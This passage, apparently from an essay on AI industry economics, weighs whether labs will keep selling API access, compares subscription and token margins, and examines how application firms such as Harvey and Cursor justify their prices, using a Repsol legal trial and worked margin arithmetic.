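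Claude Code makes this argument less reassuring for the startups. If two or three products matter most, the lab will want to own them, and it can see from API sales which kinds of product are growing. A founder who expects the lab to copy a successful idea has less reason to build on its API. But a lab that closed its API would have to come up with every product idea itself, and a competitor could take the customers it had turned away.

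Lambert's forecast also assumes that products earn higher margins than API calls, which isn't clearly true in coding. A subscriber who pays $200 and uses $5,000 of tokens at list price brings in 4 cents for every dollar an API customer would pay. Subscriptions are more profitable than the API only if most subscribers use little. When compute is scarce, a lab gives up API sales to serve its heaviest subscribers, so it may prefer to limit subscriptions. Anthropic still gets most of its revenue from usage-based billing, which suggests that metered sales aren't in decline, though this revenue includes companies that pay for Claude Code by the token as well as API sales.

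The API could also survive without being very profitable. If customers use open-weight models for the easy work and the labs' own products for the most valuable work, Amodei and Lambert could both be partly right.

### How application firms defend their prices

*Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes application firms as facing competition from all sides. The labs are moving into their markets, older software companies hold the customers' data, and agent platforms are taking over the workflows. Coding agents also make it cheaper for a business to build its own application.

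Tugce Erten of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is more hopeful. Erten (2026) argues in *How AI Applications Earn Their Premium* that an application firm has to do the whole job better than the customer could with a general-purpose model, supply information more cheaply than the customer could collect it, and prove what the product is worth before setting a price. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Harvey and Cursor, so it profits if application firms can keep their prices high.

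Erten's main example is a test by the legal department of Repsol, a Spanish energy company. The department compared Harvey with Microsoft Copilot and a tool Repsol had built itself, without telling the judges which answer came from which product. The judges rated Harvey's answers best. Harvey also did best on accuracy and time saved in an eight-week trial with 50 lawyers, and Repsol bought it for the whole department.

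Harvey says the lawyers now save four to six hours a week. At its list price of about $1,200 a month, Repsol would be paying roughly $46–69 for each hour saved, which is a good deal if a lawyer's time costs more. But the figures come from Harvey, and although it beat an office assistant and an in-house prototype, the test didn't include a legal product from either of its suppliers, OpenAI or Anthropic. Erten also quotes a buyer at a professional-services firm who saw little reason to pay extra when a direct prompt to a frontier model gave a better result.

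The argument about information is stronger. One software company that Erten spoke to has pricing data from about 3,000 businesses. If such a database costs $3 million a year to maintain and has 100 customers, the company can charge each of them $60,000 and bring in twice what it spends, while a customer would have to spend far more than that fee to build anything similar. A better model doesn't remove that advantage, because the model doesn't have the data.

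*You Are Not a Model, Don't Price Per Token*, from a16z, warns application firms against charging by the token, since that ties their price to something that keeps getting cheaper. Charging per contract reviewed avoids this, but the application firm then bears the risk that a difficult contract will need many more tokens than usual. Cursor moved toward charging by the token in 2025 because of this kind of risk.

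Erten found that 94% of 100 business buyers surveyed in August 2026 expected to spend more on language models, and 37% expected their spending to at least double. These figures don't show whether the money will go to model developers or to the platforms and applications above them.

Erten (2026) was more worried in an April article, *Surviving AI Price Wars Without Destroying Your Business*, because new companies were arriving every week and using investors' money to undercut existing ones. But a16z's *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche* argues that a low gross margin today is a poor guide to a company's future, because AI applications keep their customers and sell them more over time.

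Cheaper models could raise application firms' margins a lot if the firms can keep the savings. Take a firm with the average gross margin of 38%, which spends $62 on direct costs for every $100 of sales. If all of that pays for model use and token prices fall 41%, the cost drops to about $37 and the margin rises to 63%. If competition then forces the firm to cut its own prices by 41%, the margin returns to 38%, and gross profit on the same work falls from the original $38 to about $22.
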